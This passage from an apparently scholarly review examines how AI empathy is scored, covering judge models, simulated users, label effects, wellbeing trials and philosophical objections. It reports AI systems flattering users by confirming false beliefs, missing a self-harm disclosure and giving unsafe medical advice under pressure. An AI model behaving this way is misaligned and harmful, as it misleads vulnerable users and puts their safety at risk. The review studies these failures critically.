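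Scores for single turns show more than the average does. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged a mediocre 6.8 for crisis detection over the ten turns, but its score fell to 3.6 at the second and third turns, when the teenager was disclosing the self-harm, and it missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. In another conversation, a lonely retiree becomes dependent on the system, and GPT-4o's score fell from 10 at the first turn to 4 at the eighth.

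Keeman and Keeman suggest measuring how many turns in a row a system gives unsafe advice. When a manipulative user pressed for medical advice, o4-mini scored only 3 to 4 for advice safety in five consecutive turns, while GPT-4o repeatedly lapsed and recovered. Counting bad turns would not distinguish five scattered lapses from five in a row, which may be more dangerous because no safer advice comes in between.

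The finding about empathy is weaker than the title suggests. The median was 9 out of 10 for all three models, which left little room for a better model to stand out. The comparison also differs from the one users were making, because they knew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, while the study used it through OpenAI's programming interface with its own short instruction. This could matter a good deal, since two versions of GPT-4o differed by 48 points in the test by Zhang, Ma and colleagues. GPT-5-mini was also the smallest model of its generation.

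Keeman and Keeman propose that the complaints arose because GPT-4o was less predictable and people remember its best moments. They didn't ask any users, and o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's. The scores came from EmpathyC, a product of the first author's company, and had not yet been compared with clinicians' ratings.

Because the user's messages were fixed, the method can't show whether a good reply helped. A system that won the teenager's trust at the second turn would face the same third message as one that ignored the disclosure. The curves show how the quality of replies varied over the same sequence of user messages, and each point is a score for a single turn that takes the earlier turns into account.

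### Divergence in understanding

Mood, tactics and clinical safety could all look good while the system and the user mean different things. *Empathy as Predictive Misalignment Tolerance* (Arman, 2026) treats this difference as central to empathy. In Arman's account, called Interpretive Error Tolerance, empathy keeps disagreement between two people's interpretations within bounds without trying to remove it. One person's view overrides the other's if the bounds are too narrow, and the two misunderstand each other if the bounds are too wide.

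Arman treats misunderstanding as the main source of information about how well a conversation is going, and suspects that a system that never notices a misunderstanding is not regulating the conversation well. This fits Rogers's discussion group, where two wrong guesses helped a man find the word "disappointed".

Arman turns the idea into a rule. Let Δ(t) be the divergence between the two interpretations at turn t, and θ(t) the amount that the system tolerates before it attempts a repair, such as a request for clarification. The threshold then changes as follows:

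θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η × (σ(Δ(t)) − σ*)

Here σ is the recent variance of the divergence, σ* is a target for that variance, and η sets how quickly the threshold adapts. The threshold rises when the divergence becomes erratic, which allows more divergence, and falls when the divergence settles down.

The rule deals sensibly with a steady misunderstanding. If a system misreads someone by 0.5 at every turn and starts with a threshold of 0.6, and the threshold falls by 0.02 a turn because the variance is below target, it drops below 0.5 at the sixth update and the system asks what it has got wrong. But the rule doesn't stop the threshold from falling further. In a calm conversation with a divergence of only 0.1, it would keep falling until the system asked about trivial differences. The system would also become slower to intervene when the conversation suddenly became confusing.

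Arman tested the rule in two computational probes, using everyday dialogues rather than emotional support conversations. A program converted each turn into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured divergence as the distance between embeddings. Arman then inserted noise into the dialogues and compared no repair, repair with a fixed threshold, and repair with the adaptive rule. Repair meant removing suspect turns or giving them less weight, and did not involve asking anyone a question.

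The first probe measured each turn's distance from a running summary of the conversation and deleted turns that were too far from it. Both kinds of repair did worse than no repair at every level of noise. Ordinary conversation varies so much that even clean turns were typically 0.6 to 0.8 from the summary, so the program deleted most of the material.

For the second probe, Arman measured each turn's distance from the first two turns, which never contained noise, and reduced the weight of suspect turns instead of deleting them. This distance separated clean from noisy turns fairly well. Given one of each, it would identify the noisy one 83 per cent of the time. The two outcomes were retrieval accuracy, which was how often the program picked the true next message from 20 candidates, and preserved meaning, which was how similar the program's summary was to a summary of the clean conversation.

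| Noise rate | Effect of repair on retrieval accuracy | Effect of repair on preserved meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.060 | −0.079 |
| 0.15 | −0.142 | −0.050 |
| 0.30 | −0.050 | −0.012 |
| 0.45 | −0.022 | +0.040 |
| 0.60 | +0.040 | +0.094 |

These figures average the results for the fixed and adaptive thresholds because the adaptive rule did no better than the fixed one, and their retrieval accuracies differed by at most 0.005. But the experiment barely tested adaptation, since the adaptive threshold only moved from 0.500 to 0.508 over seven turns. Arman fixed the settings in advance and chose not to keep adjusting them until the adaptive rule did better. This makes the negative result credible, but a faster rule might still help.

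With no noise, repair lowered retrieval accuracy from 0.600 to 0.540. It improved retrieval only at the heaviest noise, and that gain was not statistically significant. Repair preserved the overall meaning better only at noise rates of 0.45 and above, and at 0.60 the score for meaning was 0.784 with repair and 0.690 without. The threshold is one likely reason for the losses. Clean turns were on average 0.70 away from the opening (standard deviation 0.165), so if the distances were normally distributed, a threshold of 0.5 would treat nearly nine in ten clean turns as suspect.

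Arman thinks the pattern is to be expected from a system that gives up detail to stay in contact. A simpler explanation is that discarding unusual material helps only when much of it is noise. The gain in meaning may also partly result from the method, because the program gave most weight to turns that resembled an opening known to be clean.

A change of subject can produce the same distance between embeddings as a misunderstanding, and the distance can be small when two people use nearly the same words but mean different things. In the funeral conversation, both sides talk about the eulogy throughout, so the distances might stay small even if the system completely misunderstands the woman.

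### One man, two conversations

Suppose a man writes that he is clearing his late father's house and has been standing in the workshop for an hour. One system asks what it is about the workshop, and he says he was never allowed to touch the tools. The system then asks whether he wanted to be a carpenter too. He writes, "No, that's not it at all." The system says it misread him and asks what it meant to him that his father kept the tools to himself. He answers that it meant he would ruin them, and that some nights he thinks everyone would manage better without him.

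The system misses the last remark and asks when his father first said such a thing. After he describes an afternoon when he was nine, the system finally asks whether he has been thinking of ending his life. He says no, but adds that he has wanted for forty years to tell someone about that afternoon, and that he is going to keep the plane.

Another system receives the same first message. It tells him that his feelings are natural, then that grief comes in waves, then that he is stronger than he thinks. It then suggests a cup of tea and finally offers to help him make a list. He thanks it each time, feels a little better, and never mentions his father's opinion of him.

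Let his mood in the first conversation be 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60, and in the second 0.30, 0.40, 0.40, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45. The measures would then disagree about which system did better:

| What the measure tracks | System that asks | System that soothes | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mood | 0.27 | 0.43 | Soothes |
| ETV | 0.049 | 0.020 | Asks |
| Final mood | 0.60 | 0.45 | Asks |
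| Stickiness | 1 | 0 | Soothes |
| Crisis detection | Fails at one turn | Nothing to detect | Soothes |
| Handling of misunderstanding | Corrects a wrong guess | Never notices one | Asks |

The first system gets the worst possible stickiness score because every reply contains a question, although those questions lead him to the afternoon he wanted to talk about. The second has a perfect record on crisis detection because he never tells it about those nights.

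## Whether the scores match what people experience

Researchers could calculate every measure in that comparison without asking the man whether he felt understood. EMPA used human raters, but they were only imagining themselves in the user's place and disagreed too much to provide a standard. A score from simulated users and judge models is useful only if it predicts what real users feel during a conversation or how they fare afterwards, and preferably both.

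### How users rate their own conversations

SENSE-7, a dataset by Suh and colleagues, contains 695 conversations rated by the 109 people who had them. Over about four weeks, these users discussed topics of their choice with systems built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. Only 30 per cent of the conversations concerned personal issues, and the rest were about difficulties at work or tasks such as writing. After each conversation, the users rated every reply and then the conversation as a whole. They considered empathy relevant to only 46 per cent of turns, so a test that scores every reply probably includes many that users would leave out.

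The ratings depended partly on who gave them. Suh and colleagues modelled the overall ratings using features of the system, the conversation and the user, which together explained 29 per cent of the variance. Another 20 per cent came from lasting differences between users that these features did not capture. A judge model given only the transcript can't take into account whether the user tends to give high or low ratings.

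The influence of context is less clear. People wanted more empathy for personal issues than for information tasks, but neither the topic nor the amount of empathy they wanted significantly predicted their later ratings. The effect of context is easier to see in their comments. One user who wanted advice on leadership skills typed "simple steps to adopt" and got a reply about adopting a child. The same user marked replies down for lacking videos they had never asked for.

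Users also noticed whether a system built on what they had told it. One user, worried about several projects, received seven suggestions and said the list was overwhelming. The system apologised and sent another list, and the user rated that reply as poor. Another user mentioned cutting a dog's walks short and felt heard when the system brought this up later. Conversations with poor replies got lower overall ratings. The poor replies may have caused this, but a user who was already annoyed might have marked down both the reply and the conversation.

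Suh and colleagues also tested whether a judge model, GPT-4o, could predict the users' ratings. It read 672 of the conversations in full and rated each from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between its ratings and the users' was only 0.369. It matched the user's rating exactly 48.7 per cent of the time, but always answering "very good" would have been right 47 per cent of the time. It came within one point 96 per cent of the time, but always answering "good" would have done so 97 per cent of the time, because users rated only 20 of the 672 conversations below neutral. Newer models might do better, and so might GPT-4o on conversations that vary more in quality.

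For this test, Suh and colleagues defined the user's rating of a conversation as the average of that user's ratings of the replies, although the users had also rated each conversation as a whole. The correlation of 0.369 therefore shows how well a judge model predicts that average. How well it would predict the user's overall impression is still unknown.

### Agreement with experts and agreement with recipients

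Judge models agree much better with experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models answered 21 questions from four rating schemes about the conversations. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

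Pairs of experts had a median agreement of 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.60, while the crowdworkers' was 0.33 (the paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its results table supports 0.33). The comparison slightly favours Gemini because its ratings were compared with the median of three experts, which varies less than one expert's ratings. Even so, a judge model seems able to replace an expert on many of these questions.

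Gemini agrees with the experts most when the evidence is plain in the text. Its agreement with them was 0.86 on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, but only 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions. Agreement between experts on the second question was 0.49. EMPA relies on a judge model to detect harmful replies, so its developers would need to check separately how well the judge does this.

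One of the four datasets also has ratings from the people who received the replies. Experts' agreement with these recipients was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for crowdworkers. Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowdworkers may both rate generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings look alike. Kappa also falls when one group gives higher ratings throughout, even if both groups rank the replies in the same order. The figure of 0.11 may therefore overstate the disagreement, but it does not support using experts' ratings in place of recipients'.

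Researchers also can infer almost nothing about a judge model's agreement with recipients from its good agreement with experts. Suppose the judge's ratings correlate at 0.60 with the experts' and the experts' correlate at 0.11 with the recipients'. The judge's correlation with recipients could then be anything from −0.73 to 0.86. It would be about 0.07 (0.60 × 0.11) if the judge's ratings were related to the recipients' only through the experts' ratings. Researchers therefore have to compare judges with recipients directly, as Suh and colleagues did.

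Experts and recipients may also be right about different things. An expert can see that a reply praises the user instead of addressing the problem, even if the user enjoys it. But only the user knows whether they felt understood, just as only the client does in therapy.

### The same words under a different label

People often rate replies from language models above replies from other people. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters judged replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Replies from three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, and replies from people with a background in psychology averaged 3.71.

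Knowing the source changes these ratings. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) separated who wrote a message from who the recipient thought had written it. Messages from AI made people feel more heard than messages from humans, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI, which is called the label effect. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate, so people felt equally heard by either source.

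*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but participants rated them as more empathic and supportive when the replies were labelled as human-written. Participants who suspected, without being prompted, that AI had helped the supposed human also gave lower ratings.

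The only available effect size is fairly small. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, a human label raised empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations compared with an AI label. This means a randomly chosen reader who saw the human label would give a higher rating than one who saw the AI label about 58 per cent of the time. Advice labelled as joint work by a human and AI was rated no more empathetic than advice labelled as AI.

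A machine label can also help. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 people on support after minor upsets, such as a rude remark. People were less afraid of being judged when the support came from AI, and this improved how they felt right afterwards. A user who is ashamed of something might therefore benefit from knowing that no human is reading.

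If empathy means received empathy, these experiments show that it is not a property of the system alone. In Zhang and colleagues' persona test, the score for a fixed reply fell when the user's needs changed. In these experiments, the reply and the needs stay the same, and only the user's belief about the source changes.

An AI label could change how systems rank because it does not lower all ratings equally. Rubin and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the user's feelings and caring about them. Suppose that with a human label, a system that says it shares the user's pain scores 74, and one that shows it has understood the problem scores 70. If an AI label lowers the first score by 12 points and the second by 4, they become 62 and 66, and the order reverses. Anyone who tests systems with simulated users should therefore specify what those users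 believe they are talking to.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

People who talk to simulated users often find them believable. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people tried to support language models that played someone with a problem such as losing a job. Afterwards, 91 per cent said the problems seemed quite or very realistic. But this question was about the problems, and a simulated user can describe a realistic problem yet react unrealistically to support.

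Peer supporters who talked to a simulated client in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) found its emotions credible enough to keep the conversation going. One objected that "Real people don't speak in paragraphs", and two found the client unusually cooperative or emotionally stable for someone in distress. These are only a few people's impressions, but they are consistent with *CounselTraj*, which reported that clients written by language models described their problems at length from the start.

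The best measurements of how simulated users affect scores come from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with real people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant details, put up with the agent's mistakes and never became truly frustrated. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that none closely reproduced the range of real users' behaviour.

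We might expect a similar bias in emotional conversations, where patience and openness matter even more. A simulated user might keep talking after three platitudes, when a real person would have ended the conversation.

The most important question for a trajectory-level score is whether a particular reply affects the simulated user as it would affect the real person. A general resemblance between the two doesn't establish this. The human check in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* came closer to testing it, but the participants were predicting the mood of a fictional character.

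### What happens over weeks of use

Users who perceive more empathy in a conversation are also more satisfied with it. Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, found a correlation of 0.64 in the SENSE-7 data. But the same people gave both ratings within minutes of each other, and satisfaction at the end of a conversation may not lead to lasting benefit.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether feeling understood benefits people. The researchers used steering to make five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned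 a month later.

The warm versions raised perceived understanding by 10 points out of 100 compared with the cold ones, but also made users 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Users did not find the warm versions more helpful, and four weeks of use did not discernibly improve emotional or social health. On average across all versions, perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week, while sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.9.

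This is good evidence that a system can make people feel more understood without improving their lives over a month. It is weaker evidence about adaptive empathy, because the warm versions in Kirk and colleagues' study joked, expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have their own experiences, none of which requires learning what helps a particular user. A system that understood its users better might raise ratings by the same amount and help those users more. However, giving the system access to a user's earlier conversations made no difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful the user found it, which is surprising if continuity matters as much as the SENSE-7 comments suggest.

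Repeated conversations may do harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Compared with a control group, they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant but ate more meals alone. The experiment shows the effect of asking people to have these conversations, including people who would not have chosen to. It can't show whether a more empathic system would have done better.

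In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-term students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a randomly chosen fellow student or writing a short daily journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to the University of British Columbia's summary, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Freeland Fisher adds in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that conversations with the chatbot generally made students feel good at the time.

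Studies of dependence are harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people in which heavier use was associated with more emotional dependence. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so dependence may have led to heavier use. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected on the broader measure later used chatbots more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

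Some systems seem to help users. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* finds stronger evidence of short-term benefit from chatbots that deliver structured therapy than from companion chatbots. Any benefit from a therapy chatbot could come from its exercises, whether or not users feel understood.

Empathy might also help without users noticing it. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, had people use three versions of an exercise coach over six weeks. Users could hardly tell which version was most empathic, but their intention to follow its advice rose faster with that version than with the least empathic one, by about half a point on a five-point scale over the six weeks. The analysis includes only 13 of the 33 people who started, and average intention was slightly lower with the most empathic version, so the result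 at most justifies a larger study.

Feeling understood in a conversation has therefore not been shown to be associated with benefits over weeks. Only Kirk and colleagues' trial measured both directly, and it found more perceived understanding but no better health. The French and Canadian experiments measured whether people enjoyed the conversations, which is a less direct measure of feeling understood, and their results are consistent with this.

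### A study to test the scores

Researchers could test the scores by recruiting 1,200 adults who each have a real problem to talk about and are in no immediate danger. They would randomly assign 800 of them to one of eight dialogue systems, 100 to each, and ask the other 400 to keep a journal. Participants would talk to their system or write in their journal twice a week for four weeks. All the users would know they were talking to a machine, so the label would be the same for every system.

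Immediately after each reply, users would rate how well the system understood what they meant, on a scale from 0 to 100. They would also rate each conversation as a whole. Stopping to rate every reply may change how a conversation feels, so a random quarter of users would give only the overall rating.

At two random turns in each conversation, the system would write two replies, one asking what the user meant and the other offering comfort. A judge model would read the earlier turns and score both replies. If the scores were equal, the program would choose between them at random. In the funeral conversation, for example, when the woman says that she and her mother had not spoken for six years, the system might either ask about those years or offer sympathy. A safety check would suspend the random choice whenever a user seemed at risk.

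If users who got the question felt better understood three turns later, the turn-level score would have missed part of that reply's value. But a good question may lead to better replies later, which would also raise the average of the turn-level scores, so this result alone would not show that researchers need a trajectory-level score.

The researchers would therefore compare two predictions of each user's wellbeing eight weeks after the last conversation. One would use the user's wellbeing at the start and the average of the turn-level scores, and the other would add a trajectory-level score such as EMPA's. The same judge models should produce both kinds of score, and none of these models should have written any of the replies, a precaution that *What Users Cannot See* (2026) took. The researchers would fit both predictions on seven systems, test them on the eighth, and repeat this until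 each system had been left out once.

Suppose the first prediction explained 29 per cent of the variance in wellbeing and adding the trajectory-level score raised this to 30 per cent. A conventional test would need about 550 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, so the study could lose 30 per cent of its 800 users and still have enough. If the gain were much smaller, the simpler average would be better. With about 70 users left per system, the study could distinguish a very good system from a very bad one, but it could not rank systems that were close together.

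A system might raise people's wellbeing while making them more dependent on it, so the researchers would also measure loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use with the questionnaires listed in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). They would also ask how much time people spent with others and whether their original problem had improved.

The same data could also test simulated users. A language model would receive a participant's background and the conversation up to a given reply, then predict how well understood that participant felt. Comparing its predictions with the actual ratings would show whether it simulates that person accurately. To be worth using, it should also predict better than a program that always gives the average rating. In SENSE-7, GPT-4o barely did so on exact matches.

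The journal group would show whether the conversations helped at all. If users of even the highest-scoring systems fared no better than people who kept a journal, the scores might still measure how understood people feel, but developers could not use them as evidence that their systems help people.

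## Whether helping someone over a conversation amounts to empathy

If such a study found that trajectory-level scores predicted people's wellbeing, developers could say that high-scoring systems help. They could not yet say that the systems empathise, because something can improve wellbeing without empathy, as regular exercise does. Critics object that making someone feel better is different from understanding them, and that empathy requires feeling, which a language model may lack.

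### Relief and understanding

The objection about relief can be set out in four steps:

1. Tests like EMPA score a system by how far it moves a person towards relief.
2. A system can bring relief without understanding the person, or understand the person without bringing relief.
3. Empathy requires understanding.
4. So these scores do not measure empathy.

The objection's first step fits the tests that track a user's mood better than it fits EMPA, whose judge gives points for insight as well as comfort. The conclusion also needs more support. A thermometer measures the height of a column of liquid, and doctors can use it because the height follows the temperature. A relief score could be just as useful if relief usually followed understanding. The objection therefore depends on how relief and understanding can occur without each other, and four cases show different ways this can happen.

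A widower tells a friend that he still lays two places for dinner. The friend sees that he doesn't want to feel better yet, because that would seem like leaving his wife behind, and says so. He nods and goes on grieving. A mood score would give the friend almost no credit, and EMPA would give somewhat more. Suppose the widower starts at (−6, −12, −12), like the woman with the eulogy, and each of six replies makes modest progress on the cognitive and affective axes but none on the proactive one. He ends at (0, −6, −12), and his distance from relief has fallen by only a quarter, from 18 units to 13.4. The friend, whose replies have an average cos θ of 0.57, might still succeed by EMPA's other route, which is for people who can't reach relief in one conversation.

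Relief may also be the wrong goal for him. In *Computer says "No"*, Curry and Cercas Curry argue that emotions guide how people understand the world and act in it, so soothing an emotion has consequences. They object to systems that soothe users "without a real basis" and so push them towards unvarying happiness. If grief is a fitting response to his wife's death, a score that counts every reduction in grief as progress misrepresents what he needs.

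Flattery produces the opposite error. A man says his manager passed him over for promotion because she envies him, when he has missed four deadlines. A system that agrees with him will improve his mood and earn a high mood score. EMPA's judge would probably reward it too, unless the persona card mentioned the deadlines. The judge checks for gushing, slogans and jargon, and a reply such as "It must be hard when she can see how good you are" contains none of these.

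This worry has empirical support. In *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues that found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. Sharma and colleagues traced the problem to training, in which human raters and the models trained to imitate them sometimes preferred convincing replies that confirmed a user's belief to accurate ones. A developer who used mood as a training reward would add to the pressure toward sycophancy.

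The simple learning rule from the two-choice experiment also brings relief, by repeating whatever worked last time, but it represents nothing about the person. A mood score correctly measures the relief but not the missing understanding, which shows only when the situation changes. Suppose comfort has been working, the rule values it at 0.8 and advice at 0.5, and the user then writes that the undertaker needs a decision within the hour. A listener who understood this would turn to the decision at once. With a learning rate of 0.3, the rule would offer comfort twice more, lowering its estimate of comfort's value to 0.56 and then 0.39, before trying advice. Over a long conversation, those two replies would hardly change the total mood score.

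A fraudster on a dating site notices that a woman misses having someone ask about her day. He asks every evening for three months, then asks for money. He understands her, and until he asks for money, every conversation leaves her happier. His high empathy score is correct if empathy is only cognitive, but wrong if it includes concern. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, ask whether a system with good cognitive empathy and no emotional empathy would be "psychopathic". Fabes and colleagues are more cautious about the comparison, because people with psychopathic traits have impaired emotional responses, while a language model has none to impair. A system could also do harm without a bad motive of its own. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, warn that its expressions of empathy could lead users to put its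 creators' interests before their own.

### Adding accuracy, concern and goals

Test designers could add a rating of how accurate the system's picture of the person is. This would give the widower's friend the credit he deserves, but it would also raise the fraudster's score. It would expose the learning rule if the test included a sudden change like the undertaker's deadline, but it would expose the flatterer only if the judge knew about the missed deadlines.

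Concern is harder to rate because "I care about you" is easy to write. Designers would learn more from cases where concern conflicts with another incentive. For instance, at two in the morning a companion app might suggest that a lonely user ring her sister, although this would end the conversation. Over time, such a test could catch the fraudster, but not a flatterer who sincerely wants the man to feel better.

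They could also ask whether the conversation served the person's own goals. The widower wanted to talk about his wife without anyone hurrying him, and his friend let him. The woman on the dating site did not want to lose her savings. But the man with the missed deadlines may only want to hear that he is right, and some users have worse goals. Inzlicht and colleagues give the example of a system that validates someone's wish to exploit the people close to them. To handle these cases, designers would have to use the goals a person would have if they knew the relevant facts, with some limit on goals that harm others. A judge model would then have to estimate both those goals and the harm to others.

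| Case | Mood score alone | Adding accuracy | Adding concern | Adding the person's goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend of the widower | Too low | Repairs it | Helps | Repairs it |
| Flatterer | Too high | Repairs it if the judge has the facts | May not help | Fails if the man wants flattery |
| Learning rule | Too high for understanding | Repairs it if the situation changes | Doesn't test understanding | Doesn't test understanding |
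| Fraudster | Too high if empathy includes concern | Makes it worse | Repairs it if concern has a cost | Repairs it if the test follows the outcome |

The ranking also depends on how designers combine the ratings. Suppose the friend gets 10 for relief and 90 for accuracy, and the flatterer gets the reverse. Any formula that treats relief and accuracy alike will rank the friend and the flatterer equally, whether it averages the two ratings, multiplies them or takes the lower one. Weighting accuracy more heavily would separate them, but the more weight it got, the less the total would reflect relief.

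It seems better to report the ratings separately. Davis, whose 1980 questionnaire separated perspective-taking from concern, gives similar advice in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. When someone claims that AI provides empathy, he wants to know whether they mean messages that show understanding or compassion. In a forthcoming paper, he and his co-authors keep "empathy" as an umbrella term and recommend that researchers make claims only about its parts. Following this advice, a developer could report that a system moves people towards relief without saying whether it understands them.

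Which parts of empathy matter also depends on how the AI is used. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) contrasts an AI care assistant, which may only need to help, with therapy and long-term treatment of illness, where it may be essential that patients feel truly cared for.

### The case that empathy requires feeling

A system could pass all these tests and still, on some views, not empathise. Montemayor and colleagues argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They define clinical empathy as imagining, under the guidance of emotion, what a particular moment is like for a patient. Their argument for impossibility runs roughly as follows:

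1. Empathy requires resonance with another person's changing emotions, and attention that a wish to help directs.
2. AI systems have no emotions with which to resonate and no wish to help.
3. So AI systems cannot empathise, however good their results.

They support the first step with evidence from medicine. Patients often hint at a worry, for example by mentioning that a headache keeps coming back, and say more only when they sense that the doctor has noticed its importance. They are more likely to follow treatment when they trust the doctor, and that trust depends partly on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried. Cancer patients who feel that their doctor empathises also cope better with the diagnosis. But these findings depend on what patients perceive. A doctor who only seemed worried might have the same effect, so the findings don't show that resonance has to take place.

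Montemayor and colleagues require an empathiser to follow the other person's emotional shifts attentively, but not to have conscious feelings. They write that the provider of empathy "needs no qualitative states", and that a conscious machine would also fail if it lacked the right motives. Leaving out conscious feelings strengthens their case in one respect, because they need no theory of consciousness. It also makes the first requirement look more like something a machine could meet, since following emotional shifts is close to what EMPA tries to measure.

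They have two further reasons for thinking that machines fall short. First, they argue that people do not work out someone's sadness by observing their own inner states and matching them to the other person's face, whereas AI can only reason by that kind of analogy. This may be true of some imaginable machines, but it is not true of a language model. According to Fabes and colleagues, a model links features of a message, such as hedging, abruptness or repetition, with the emotional language that accompanied such features in its training text. It does not need to consult any emotions of its own.

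The other reason is that, they say, a system without a wish to help can only be right by accident. A system that adapted well to hundreds of different people would not be right by accident in the ordinary sense, because it would also have done well if those people had been slightly different. But reliability is not the same as a wish to help, since a thermostat reliably keeps a nursery warm with no concern for the baby. The remaining dispute is about what a motive requires beyond reliability, and reliable replies can't settle it.

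Montemayor and colleagues' moral objection applies even to a good imitation of empathy. They think it wrong to comfort people with dementia by letting them believe that a machine cares. They are less concerned about competent adults who know what they are using, and accept that a "smart journal" could help such people reflect on their feelings. They object to calling this empathy, because health systems under financial pressure might then offer it in place of a nurse's time, and patients might come to expect less. The same objection applies to calling a leaderboard for these systems an empathy leaderboard.

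### A listener with limited time

Perry, who also worked on the experiments with human and AI labels, gives two reasons why people value human empathy more. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote both from her 2023 article, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. First, people who know that AI wrote the words lose any sense that someone genuinely shares their pain or joy. Second, because AI puts in no time or emotion, its attention can't show that the recipient has "any unique importance". In a February 2026 talk, reported in The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), Perry said that people value the time and effort a listener puts in partly because humans have limited energy for care.

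Giving up time to listen can be evidence of caring. Suppose a man thinks the chances are even that a colleague cares about him. If she cares, she will give up her Saturday to listen with probability 0.8, and if she doesn't, with probability 0.1. When she turns up, the probability that she cares rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. A chatbot would have listened all Saturday whether or not it cared, so its listening wouldn't change his estimate of whether it does. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) similarly proposes that human empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment, and that it does so less when it takes little effort or is automated.

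This explains why an hour of a friend's time can mean more than an hour of better-worded support. It doesn't show that a listener who gives up nothing to listen fails to understand, or even doesn't care. A child would also learn little about how much a parent cares from being listened to if the parent had endless patience. A company could make its system's attention scarce, for instance by allowing each copy one user a day, but that attention would be no better as evidence of care, because the company would have chosen the limit and the system would have given up nothing.

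Tagesson and Stenseke reply that the value of empathy does not depend only on what recipients believe. A parent's empathy is still valuable if the child doubts it. They are right, but by the same reasoning, a user's belief in a system's concern does not make the concern real. They also cite an experiment in which people who believed an AI had a caring motive found it more empathetic, and conclude that attitudes can change. The experiment shows how easily impressions change, but gives no reason to think the new ones are more accurate.

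Tagesson and Stenseke's answer to the argument from cost is weaker. They cite another study, in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from a different group. The recipients would hardly have thought the hugs less genuine. But people who believe that empathy is unlimited still have limited time. Tagesson and Stenseke also imagine a personalised system that cares more for its own user than for anyone else. Such a system might feel less generic, though a company could run a million copies, each caring most for a different person.

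In a 2024 comment, Shteynberg and colleagues ask whether it matters if empathic AI has no empathy. They compare such AI to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experience they like without them knowing it isn't real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and know people as well as feel that they do. Similarly, someone may want a listener who cares, not only the experience of having one.

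The comparison is weaker for users who know they are talking to a machine, since nobody has deceived them. Some philosophers think these users treat a chatbot as a character in an interactive story, and Inzlicht and colleagues compare them to viewers absorbed in a television drama. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that this view is useful but does not remove the ethical concerns. Unlike a viewer moved by a television character, a user may rely on the chatbot for advice, for example about whether to leave a marriage.

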